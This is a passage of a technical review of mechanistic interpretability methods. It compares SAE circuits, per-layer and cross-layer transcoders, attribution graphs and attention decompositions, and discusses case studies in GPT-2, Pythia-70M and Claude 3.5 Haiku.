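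Integrated gradients do give each feature a share of the change in y. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), y stays at 0 for the first half and rises in the second, so the gradient averages 0.5 for each feature. The two scores add up to the total change in y, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness (the third use of that word in this field). However, we can't use a feature's share to predict what happens when that feature is removed. Removing one feature brings the AND neuron down to zero but leaves the OR neuron unchanged, so we can't tell from scores of 0.5 alone whether both features are necessary or either one is enough.

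These shares also depend on moving the two features together. If x₁ goes from 0 to 1 while x₂ stays at 1, the AND neuron's output rises from 0 to 1 and x₁ gets a credit of 1. Marks and colleagues write their formula for a single node, where it approximates the exact effect of patching that node rather than dividing credit.

Removing one feature at a time is the most direct test, and it correctly measures the effect of removing that feature alone. But it misses OR relationships, where either feature is enough to produce the result, so removing just one changes nothing.

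At (0, 0), both gradients of the AND neuron are zero. Switching on one feature alone would do nothing, as the gradients indicate, but switching on both would raise y to 1. Scoring one feature at a time misses this joint effect, even with exact patching. A circuit computed for this input would have no edges into the neuron, and a reader could easily conclude that neither feature affects it.

Second derivatives can partly overcome this limit. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of attribution patching into a quadratic term and a remainder, which is usually smaller. The quadratic term is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. It can be computed without building all of H, using one extra calculation that takes a moderate amount of compute. This approach requires smooth functions, such as the smooth version of ReLU in GPT-2.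 For a true ReLU, every second derivative away from the kink is zero, so the correction would add nothing at (0, 0).

### Edges run through the MLP's neurons

An edge from an upstream feature u to a downstream feature d represents the effect that u has on m by way of d. Its weight is a product of three factors:

(u′ − u) × (∂d/∂u) × (∂m/∂d).

Marks and colleagues estimate how much the edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d affects a metric m by multiplying three quantities: how much u changes, how strongly d responds to u, and how strongly m responds to d. They then average this product over their dataset.

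Take the middle factor when u comes from the residual stream before an MLP and d from the MLP's output. The MLP is still the original one, so u can reach d only by changing the inputs of the MLP's neurons. Leaving out normalisation, and assuming that d is active,

∂d/∂u = Σₖ (w · qₖ) φ′(sₖ) (pₖ · v),

where the sum runs over all the neurons. Here v is the direction of u, pₖ holds the weights from which neuron k reads, φ′(sₖ) is the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function at its current input sₖ, qₖ is the direction that the neuron writes, and w is the encoder row that detects d. Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, derive this expression in matrix form, and *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for how sparsely SAE features interact, uses it too.

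Everything in the sum is a fixed weight except the slopes. Each slope depends on the neuron's total input, and therefore on every other feature present, so the edge between the same two features can differ between prompts. Suppose only two ReLU neurons connect u to d, and the fixed weights multiply to +3 through the first and −3 through the second. If the rest of the prompt switches on only the first neuron, the edge is +3 and u excites d. If it switches on only the second, the edge is −3 and u suppresses d. If it switches on both, the edge is 0 and u has no effect on d.

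*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) argues that SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons, so the edge between two features may involve too many neurons to explain by inspecting them. In the paper's example, patching on one input may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but it doesn't show how other inputs might activate that later feature. Averaging over a dataset, as Marks and colleagues do, gives a typical weight for the edge but no rule for when the edge is strong.

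Ge and colleagues, like Ameisen and colleagues, therefore prefer transcoders. Farnik and colleagues keep SAEs but train one on an MLP's input and another on its output, with an extra penalty that pushes most of the derivatives between the two SAEs' features towards zero. This leaves fewer edges to understand, although the remaining ones still vary with the prompt.

Gradient-based edge weights can be rough estimates even for a single pair of inputs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared them with exact patching for edges between whole components, such as attention heads. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the gradients overestimated the exact effects by about a factor of two. In the worst case examined, the exact effect levelled off between the two inputs while the linear estimate kept rising. The estimates still picked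 out circuits better than a slower automated search did, so they may rank edges usefully even where the sizes are wrong. However, the paper did not test SAE features, and it used single derivatives, which are less accurate than the integrated gradients that Marks and colleagues use for nodes.

### Leaving out the indirect routes

Because of the residual stream, a feature can affect later sublayers both directly and through features in between. Let A, B and C be features in three successive sublayers, with B = 2A and C = A + B. Raising A by 1 raises C by 3, but 2 of that passes through B. If the graph includes the path A→B→C, an edge of 3 from A to C would count the effect through B twice, so the direct edge should be 3 − 2 = 1.

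Real layers have more routes. Udell lists them for one layer of GPT-2-small, where A is in the incoming residual stream, B in the attention output, C in the MLP output and D in the outgoing residual stream. To find the direct edge A→D, one has to exclude A→B→D, A→C→D and A→B→C→D. Suppose B = 2A, C = A + B and D = A + B + C. Raising A by 1 then raises D by 6. The three indirect routes account for 2, 1 and 2 of that increase, which leaves 1 for the direct edge, as before.

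In the first version of their paper, Marks and colleagues made this correction by subtracting a product from the total for each intermediate node. The product was the derivative of D with respect to that node times the derivative of that node with respect to A. With ordinary derivatives, this subtracts the route A→B→C→D twice, once for B and once for C. In the example it gives 6 − 2×2 − 1×3 = −1, which has the wrong sign. The formula was still correct for Pythia, because Pythia's attention and MLP run in parallel within a layer, so there is no route from B to C. In GPT-2, the MLP's input includes the output of attention in the same layer, so the formula would give wrong edges.

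The final version of the paper defines the direct edge as the effect of changing A while every intermediate node keeps its clean value. The implementation treats those nodes as constants during the backward pass, which blocks all the indirect routes at once and needs no subtraction.

For an edge from one layer's residual stream to the next, the constants are the complete outputs of attention and the MLP, along with their errors. The earlier feature contributes to the derivative only through the copy that the stream carries forward, so the derivative is w · v, the dot product of the later feature's encoder row and the earlier feature's direction. This is the same on every prompt where the later feature is active. SAE circuits therefore have some fixed connections, but these mostly reflect a feature persisting across layers. When the network computes something new, it does so through attention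 or an MLP, and the edge weights for those steps change with the input.

Marks and colleagues then apply a second threshold to the edges, which in most of their graphs is a tenth of the node threshold. Udell instead keeps the largest nodes in each sublayer and computes the edges between neighbours.

### Gradients through attention patterns

An attention head computes a score for each earlier position, which determines how much it copies from there. The score is a product of a query, computed at the current position, and a key, computed at the earlier one. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A feature can affect the head's output by supplying content for it to copy, or by changing the scores and therefore how much the head copies from each position.

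Marks and colleagues' gradients include effects that pass through attention patterns. They describe treating error terms and intermediate nodes as constants, but not attention patterns, and they otherwise use the ordinary backward pass through the whole model. This is an advantage over attribution graphs, which hold the patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what fixing them loses. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph with fixed patterns has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it can't explain why the model attended to that word.

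The advantage shrinks when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position. If only one score changes, its attention weight α follows an S-shaped curve with slope α(1 − α), which is almost flat near 0 and 1. For example, if α = 0.001, raising the score by 6.9 lifts the weight to 0.5, but the linear estimate predicts less than 0.01. *AtP\** (Kramár et al., 2024) found many such false negatives among queries and keys with attribution patching. It greatly reduced their number by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. Integrated gradients should also help, because some of the ten points may fall on the steep part of the curve.

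The product of query and key in the attention score also causes a problem similar to the AND neuron's. If a query feature and a key feature raise the score only when both are present, both derivatives are zero on an input with neither. When the gradient is nonzero, the edge is a single number that combines the effects of copying content and redirecting attention, so a reader cannot tell which happened.

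Kamath and colleagues analyze edges and attention scores separately. To compute the edges, they hold the attention weights fixed and record how much each head contributes. They then explain each attention score by writing it as a sum over pairs of query and key features. They use SAEs on the residual stream, although their group had built the CLT method. The number of possible paths through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. SAE features at every layer break these paths into single-layer steps. The alternatives they tried accumulated larger errors. They accepted the drawback that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear and may be highly "local" to one prompt.

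How much a circuit loses by fixing attention patterns depends on the change being studied. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that replacing a model's whole internal state at one point with the state from another input kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. Narrower replacements, along directions trained for the purpose, also had effects outside the intended route, largely through the attention weights.

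## How circuits are computed from transcoders

In an SAE circuit, an edge that crosses an MLP is a sum over the MLP's neurons, each with a slope that depends on the prompt. A transcoder replaces the neurons, so the formula no longer includes that sum. The only nonlinear steps left between two transcoder features are attention and normalisation, which most researchers hold fixed.

### Edges between per-layer transcoders

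Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda worked out the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Their transcoder takes the vector x that an MLP reads and computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b), and then TC(x) = Dz + c.

The list z holds the feature activations. Each row of E is an encoder vector, which detects one feature, and the matching column of D is a decoder vector, which that feature writes. Training minimises

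‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

A transcoder's loss differs from an SAE's mainly in its target, which is the MLP's output instead of the input vector. Ge and colleagues developed the same equations and loss in parallel.

The transcoder that replaces an MLP is itself an MLP with ReLU neurons, but Ge and colleagues argue that sparsity makes its neurons interpretable. These neurons can therefore serve as the nodes of the circuit, which puts the ReLU inside a node and leaves the edges linear.

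To see this, take a feature s in layer 3 and a feature t in layer 7, at the same token. One of the terms that add up to the residual stream at layer 7 is zₛdₛ, the activation of s times its decoder vector. Feature t takes the dot product of the whole sum with its encoder vector eₜ and adds a bias. The result is its pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, s contributes

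zₛ × (dₛ · eₜ).

The first factor, the activation of s, depends on the prompt, but the second, dₛ · eₜ, is fixed once training is over. For example, if dₛ · eₜ is 0.5, s adds 2 to the pre-activation of t on a prompt where its activation is 4, and 0.5 where its activation is 1. The size of this edge therefore varies between prompts but its sign never changes, whereas the SAE edge in the last section could be +3, −3 or 0 depending on which neurons were active on the prompt.

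Ge and colleagues call this property edge invariance. If feature s was the main cause of feature t on one prompt, we can largely expect t to be active whenever s is, unless other features with negative edges to t are active.

The formula explains the pre-activation of t, but not necessarily whether t is active. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders that keep only the 1,024 largest pre-activations and set the rest to zero. The edges into a feature that is kept account for its value, but they leave out the comparison with other features that determined whether it was kept.

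Because the weights are fixed, researchers can also learn some things about a feature without running a prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda multiplied the encoder vector of a feature in GPT-2-small's first MLP by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish ones. With SAE features on either side of an MLP, researchers would have to search through many texts to find this out.

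### Features that write to several layers

In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of layer k read the residual stream xₖ at that layer and have the activations

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ).

JumpReLU returns zero for anything below a threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. The CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer k is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ.

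Here D₁ₖ holds the vectors that layer 1's features write to layer k, and so on. Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together. Their loss adds up the squared errors ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖² over the layers, where yₖ is the true MLP output, and then adds a sparsity penalty of

λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

for every feature i. The vector dᵢ consists of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants set by hand.

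The function tanh rises almost linearly at first and then levels off at 1, so for strongly active features the penalty is close to the number that are active. Including the length of the decoder vector dᵢ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

Joining the decoder vectors makes the penalty smaller for one feature that writes to several layers than for several features that each write to one. Suppose c and all the activations are 1. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined decoder of length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, so its penalty is λ tanh(2), or about 0.96λ. Four features that each write one of these vectors have a total penalty of 4λ tanh(1), or about 3.05λ. Training therefore favours a single feature where one is enough, even if the network itself takes several steps.

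### The same computation in two graphs

Suppose the MLP in layer 1 writes one unit of some direction v. The MLP in layer 2 reads v and writes one more unit of it. A feature T in layer 3 then reads a total of two units.

Per-layer transcoders would represent this with a feature A in layer 1 and a feature B in layer 2, both with an activation of 1. Three edges connect them to each other and to T.

| Edge | PLTs | CLT |
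|---|---|---|
| A→B | 1 | none |
| B→T | 1 | none |
| A→T | 1 | 2 |
| Total input to T | 2 | 2 |

In the PLT, the edge A→T has weight 1, because the residual stream carries what A writes at layer 1 directly past layer 2 to T. The CLT doesn't need B, because A can write v to the output of both MLPs. The CLT's edge A→T is then (v + v) · v = 2.

Both graphs account for all of T's input, but the CLT's is easier to read. The difference is larger in real models, where layer after layer may write the same information again. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the residual stream grows in size with depth in many models, so what an early layer wrote fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. In their PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a path of seven steps runs entirely through Copenhagen features. Long chains like this are also fragile, because if the transcoder at one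 layer lacks the feature, one can't trace the path back any further.

But the single CLT edge does not show how layer 2 came to write v. In a second network, layer 2 could write its unit of v using the same token information that layer 1 reads, without using layer 1's output. This would be a simple case of cross-layer superposition. The PLT graph would lose its edge A→B and gain an edge from the token to B, but the CLT graph would stay the same, with A→T = 2. So we cannot tell from a CLT edge whether a computation is spread over parallel layers, which CLTs were designed to capture, or is a sequence of steps that the CLT has merged.

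### The local replacement model

The local replacement model for a prompt keeps the original model's attention patterns and normalisation fixed and adds back the CLT's errors, yₖ − ŷₖ. It behaves like one large neural network spanning all the tokens, with CLT features as its neurons and JumpReLU as its only nonlinear function.

The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t is

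A(s→t) = aₛ × Σₖ dₛₖ · (Jₖeₜ).

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads the stream, and dₛₖ is what s writes to layer k. The matrix Jₖ carries eₜ, the encoder vector of t, back to where s writes. If the two features are at the same token and no attention head is involved, Jₖ leaves eₜ unchanged and each term is a plain dot product, as before. A route through a head multiplies the vector by that head's fixed matrix and by its attention weight on this prompt. Jₖ is the sum over all routes, including those that pass through several heads.

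With PLTs, the sum over k has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses PLTs to trace circuits in models that take both images and text.

It follows that the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. Feature t reads a stream that consists of token vectors, feature outputs and recorded errors, some of them copied from other positions by attention heads. Every step that brings them to t is now multiplication by a fixed matrix, so the dot product with eₜ splits into one number for each source:

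pre-activation of t = Σₛ A(s→t).

If a feature has a pre-activation of 5, its edges might be 3 from a token, 2.5 from one feature, −1 from another and 0.5 from an error node, which sum to exactly 5. Transcoders with bias vectors, like those of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, add a constant to this sum. For example, a feature that computes AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has two edges of 1 when both inputs are present, but the bias of −1 makes its activation 1 instead of 2.

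Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, describe transcoder edges as more accurate than those of SAE circuits. This is true in the sense that transcoder edges give exact effects, but those effects are in the local replacement model, whereas SAE edges estimate effects in the original network.

An exact account of the active features can also leave out what caused an output, because the cause may be that a feature is inactive. For example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) computes OR, and its ReLU unit is inactive when both inputs are present. A graph of active features would have no edges from x₁ or x₂, and y would seem to come from the constant alone. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known people suppress features for declining to answer. They found the suppressed features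 by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on at least one of the two. This works if one already suspects what has been suppressed, but otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive features to search.

### Computing and pruning the graph

One backward pass computes all the edges into a single node, as described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The program places the target node's encoder vector at that node's input as if it were a gradient and sends it backwards, treating attention patterns, normalisation and MLP outputs as constants. As in SAE circuits, holding these constant keeps indirect effects out of the edges. The edge from each earlier node is the dot product of that node's output and the vector that arrives there. For an output token,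 the starting vector is the one the model uses to score that token, minus the average over all tokens.

The number of backward passes grows with the number of active features, so the program uses only the 7,500 most influential ones. It traces back from ten output tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. This takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters.

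The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it using the same path strengths as in the replacement score. They rank the nodes by the total strength of their paths to the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges by their share of the target node's input, multiplied by that node's influence, and keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

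Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a node threshold of 95% gave a graph with 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. The default of 80% gave 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and 70% gave 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The ranking uses absolute values, so two edges of +5 and −5 into the same node both count as strong, although their effects cancel.

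Other methods prune while they search. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda start from one feature, keep its largest contributors, and then do the same for each of those. This method is simple, but it can miss a node that influences the starting feature through many weak paths.

Ge and colleagues remove weak nodes during the backward pass, so that earlier nodes get no credit for effects that pass through the removed ones. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to the output through a node that stays in the circuit and 0.6 through one that is removed. Their method credits the feature with 0.5, its contribution within the final circuit, whereas pruning after the backward pass would credit it with 1.1. On 20 sentences of the "John and Mary" type in GPT-2, their circuits recovered more of the correct answer's logit than circuits of the same size pruned after the backward pass.

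Even a pruned graph is hard to understand, so Ameisen and colleagues merge features that play the same role on a prompt into "supernodes". In the acronym prompt, for example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that matters here is that the word starts with D. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case they needed, so the final diagrams rely on human judgement.

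### Global weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the fixed part of each edge invites a more ambitious project. One could compute the weights between all pairs of features and read the model's general algorithms off them. For a CLT, the fixed weight from s to t is

V(s→t) = (Σₖ dₛₖ) · eₜ,

with the same sum over layers as before. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. In the example with layers 1 to 3, the virtual weight from A to T is 2 on any prompt. It covers only the route straight through the residual stream, because a route through attention depends on attention weights, which vary from prompt to prompt.

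The difficulty is the interference described earlier, which arises because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. In 4,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically around 1/√4000, or 0.016, in magnitude, and the largest among a million random pairs is about five times that. Real features are not random, but with millions of them in such a space, almost every pair has some weight between them.

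Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features in an 18-layer model, over about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, many were between features that were never active together.

Their remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

V(s→t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where E stands for the average over the data. They call the result the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. It estimates how much s contributes to t when t is active. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 5 to t but is never active at the same time, and another has a weight of only 0.5 but an activation of 2 whenever t is active. TWERA gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 1.

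For a feature that promotes the names of games, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts from the top of the list and kept sensible ones such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But TWERA can miss inhibition. If s always prevents t from becoming active, the two are never active together, so even a weight of −10 gets a score of zero. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many tiny virtual weights get high scores, so the statistics do more than filter out interference.

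TWERA also loses some of the generality of global weights, because its scores depend on the texts used for averaging, whereas virtual weights depend only on the transcoder. The alternative is to keep the plain weights and look only at features that are active in a narrow domain, which worked well for two-digit addition. Both approaches require choosing a set of inputs before the weights can be interpreted.

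### What frozen attention leaves out

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt from the last section, the model attends to "Sally" because the word came after an earlier "Aunt". The graph leaves out this behaviour, called induction, although it is one of the best understood in attention heads. The earlier "Aunt" may be essential to the answer, but if it acts only by directing attention, no edge represents its effect.

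The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model picked B as the correct option. They report that this problem makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

The problem is not inherent in transcoders, because one can split an attention score among pairs of features. If the stream at the query's position is a sum of features with activations fᵢ and directions vᵢ, and at the key's position a sum with activations gⱼ and directions wⱼ, then the score is

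Σᵢⱼ fᵢgⱼ (vᵢ · Mwⱼ),

where M is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. Each pair of features contributes a fixed weight times two activations. Ge and colleagues already used this in 2024. They gave GPT-2 a text in which "WebM" appears twice and asked why an induction head at the second "Web" attends to the first "M". The largest contributions came from pairing a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier one. This is the step missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph.

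One drawback is the number of feature pairs, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 terms for each head and each pair of positions, before counting errors and biases. Another is that the sum explains only a score, whereas the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

Kamath and colleagues applied this decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" appeared to combine two searches, one for any name and another for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. For the multiple-choice question, they found that the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the right option, but error nodes prevented them from fully tracing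 how the model computes that feature. Their switch to SAEs, described earlier, also removed the fixed edges through the MLPs.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few interpretable subspaces within a head's queries and keys and splits the attention scores among them, instead of producing a long list of feature pairs. Its examples come from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B.

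### Replacing attention as well

Another approach is to train a sparse substitute for attention, as transcoders are for MLPs. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report that Anthropic first tried this with a layer of many simple heads. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the group could not resolve problems in training the layer.

They had more success with multi-token transcoders, in which each feature moves between positions using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. This suggests that attention has its own superposition, with one operation spread over several heads. But multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain why the model attends where it does.

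He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a full replacement to work. Their substitute, called Lorsa, predicts the output of an attention layer using thousands of small heads, of which only a few are active at each token. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, a layer of 12 heads becomes one of about 6,000, with 64 active at a time. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction, so it has a single activation like any other feature:

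z = Σⱼ αⱼ (w · xⱼ).

Here αⱼ is the head's attention weight on position j, and w is the direction it reads from the stream xⱼ. The head can therefore be a node in the graph, and we can list the positions that contributed to it. One head that He and colleagues found performs induction only for the word "you". In the original model, two heads split this work almost equally. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of their small heads correspond to operations spread over several original heads.

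Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the attention layers it replaces. A substantial fraction of them are dead, meaning they do nothing, though *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that starting training within the directions the original heads use sharply reduces this fraction.

Researchers at Fudan University's OpenMOSS team, which includes He and Wang, have since combined Lorsa with transcoders into what they call complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that anyone can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. The graphs show attention as a separate kind of node, along with the pairs of features that caused attention from one position to another.

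This restores fixed connections through the MLPs and also gives an account of attention, but the risk of being unfaithful to the original model now applies to attention as well. Frozen attention patterns come from the original model, even if they are left unexplained. Lorsa learns new queries and keys, which He et al. found are not simply copies of the originals. An explanation of why a Lorsa head attends to a word therefore applies to the substitute, and one would have to test separately whether the original model attends there for the same reason.

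*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead of the tool. It trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights become zero, then builds CLT graphs for both versions. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse version needs on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. Having so few heads makes it practical to study what each one does. However, these circuits belong to the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may do the same things in a more complicated way.

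## Case studies of single prompts and tasks

Udell's case against SAE circuits rests on five prompts in GPT-2-small, whose circuits he read backwards from the output.

### Five prompts in GPT-2-small

He first checked the gradient method against his earlier work on the prompt "Copyright (C", where he had found what he calls causal threads, features that persist from layer to layer with the same meaning. One of these threads promoted words that begin with C. The gradient method ranked it at the top, so the method recovered at least some of the structure he already knew about.

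For each of the five prompts, he then took the feature with the largest estimated effect on the prediction and looked at the tokens it promoted.

| Prompt | GPT-2's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
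| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Code |

Udell counts the parenthesis and "question" as matches. For these two prompts, he went a step further back and listed the three features that most affected the top feature. Both lists included the same feature for casual exclamations and two features with no clear meaning, one of which appeared in both lists.

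Udell was looking for the reasons behind what the model writes into the residual stream, and he did not find them. Features related to casual exclamations do not explain why a parenthesis should close, and a feature that contributes to both a copyright notice and a line of Shakespeare probably isn't specific to either. He did find some informative pieces. For instance, removing a causal thread had sensible effects on the output, and a graph could show that one attention layer mattered a great deal.

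### What five prompts can support

Five prompts are too few to judge a method that works only some of the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied CLTs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. A method with that success rate would fail on all five of five random prompts about 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). The paper also describes its published examples as success cases, so Udell is comparing all of his own results with only the successes of another group.

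Some of his prompts are also poor tests. On two of them, GPT-2 gave its top token a probability below 10%, which leaves little to explain, yet one of these is among his two matches. He counts the "Jordan" prompt as a failure, but a feature for the surnames of famous Michaels is a sensible part of an explanation, and another feature could supply the connection to basketball.

Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a small 18-layer model, for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another runs from Jordan's name to basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the prediction but had much less effect on the other path. If the strongest feature in such a graph were one for sports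 in general, the graph would fail Udell's test.

Udell's method of ranking features, gradient times activation, may have made the problem worse because it can give a high rank to a feature that is active on almost any text. Marks and colleagues compare two prompts, which removes such features. The ranking method could explain why the same uninformative features turned up for two unrelated predictions, but Udell did not test this.

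He did not try PLTs on these prompts either, and his comparison with addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku changes the task, the tool and the model. His experiment is decent evidence that this version of the SAE method does not readily explain single predictions in GPT-2-small, but weak evidence about why.

### What SAE circuits achieved in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues got better results from SAE circuits on a grammar task, in which Pythia-70M has to match a verb to its subject. They used four kinds of sentence. The simplest begin with a phrase like "The parents". Harder ones, such as "The athlete that the managers like", put a plural noun between a singular subject and its verb, or the reverse.

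Circuits with fewer than 100 SAE nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb, while circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. Disabling a few of the SAE nodes eliminated the preference, but eliminating it by disabling neurons took hundreds of them.

The comparison somewhat favors the features. The SAE circuits rely on error nodes, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also left the first two layers out of the scoring, because features there tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words. They count any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors as a "neuron", whether or not it comes from a nonlinear function. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that about 100 neurons are enough on the same benchmark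 when the neurons are those inside the MLPs.

For "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit comes close to the pseudocode that Udell wanted. Some features detect whether "athlete" is singular or plural and promote matching verbs directly. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and move the information about number to the clause's end, where the model predicts the verb. Much of the same circuit handles phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to treat the two constructions in mostly the same way. However, this 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so the readable account covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

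Marks and colleagues also ran the method on thousands of behaviours, which they found by automatically grouping similar predictions from ordinary text. In one group, the model had seen something like "A3" earlier and predicted "4" after the next "A". The circuit contained two mechanisms, although the behaviour had looked like one. Some features recognised the earlier "A3", and others promoted the next item in a sequence. Like Udell, they had no contrasting prompts, but they averaged over many examples of the same behaviour. They looked at only some of these circuits and regard evaluating them as an open problem.

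Their most practical result concerns a classifier that uses Pythia-70M's activations to sort short biographies into professors and nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender. The researchers computed a circuit of 67 features for its decisions and looked at the texts and tokens associated with each feature. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and switched them off, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

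| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Also retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% means that they carry no information about it. The edited classifier came close to 50%, and after retraining it was about as good as one trained on balanced data, though the researchers had used no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. They could not do the same with neurons, because they could hardly interpret any of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to disable, accuracy for gender fell only to 73.2%.

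This is a success for SAE features, but it does not address Udell's complaint about the edges. The researchers judged each feature individually and did not use the edges to decide which features to remove.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Udell's example of success is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) circuit for addition. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the answer, 95, back through several parallel paths.

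One path computes the last digit. Features for numbers that end in 6 and numbers that end in 9 both feed a "lookup table" feature, which is active when the model adds one of each and promotes answers that end in 5. Another path estimates the size of the answer by combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "the sum is about 92". A third path makes a somewhat more precise estimate. Together, these paths lead the model to 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

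Ameisen and colleagues explain why something like a lookup table has to come in between. A feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of its inputs. If those inputs describe the two numbers separately, it has the form

p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c,

where u depends only on the first number, v only on the second, and c is a constant. It follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4).

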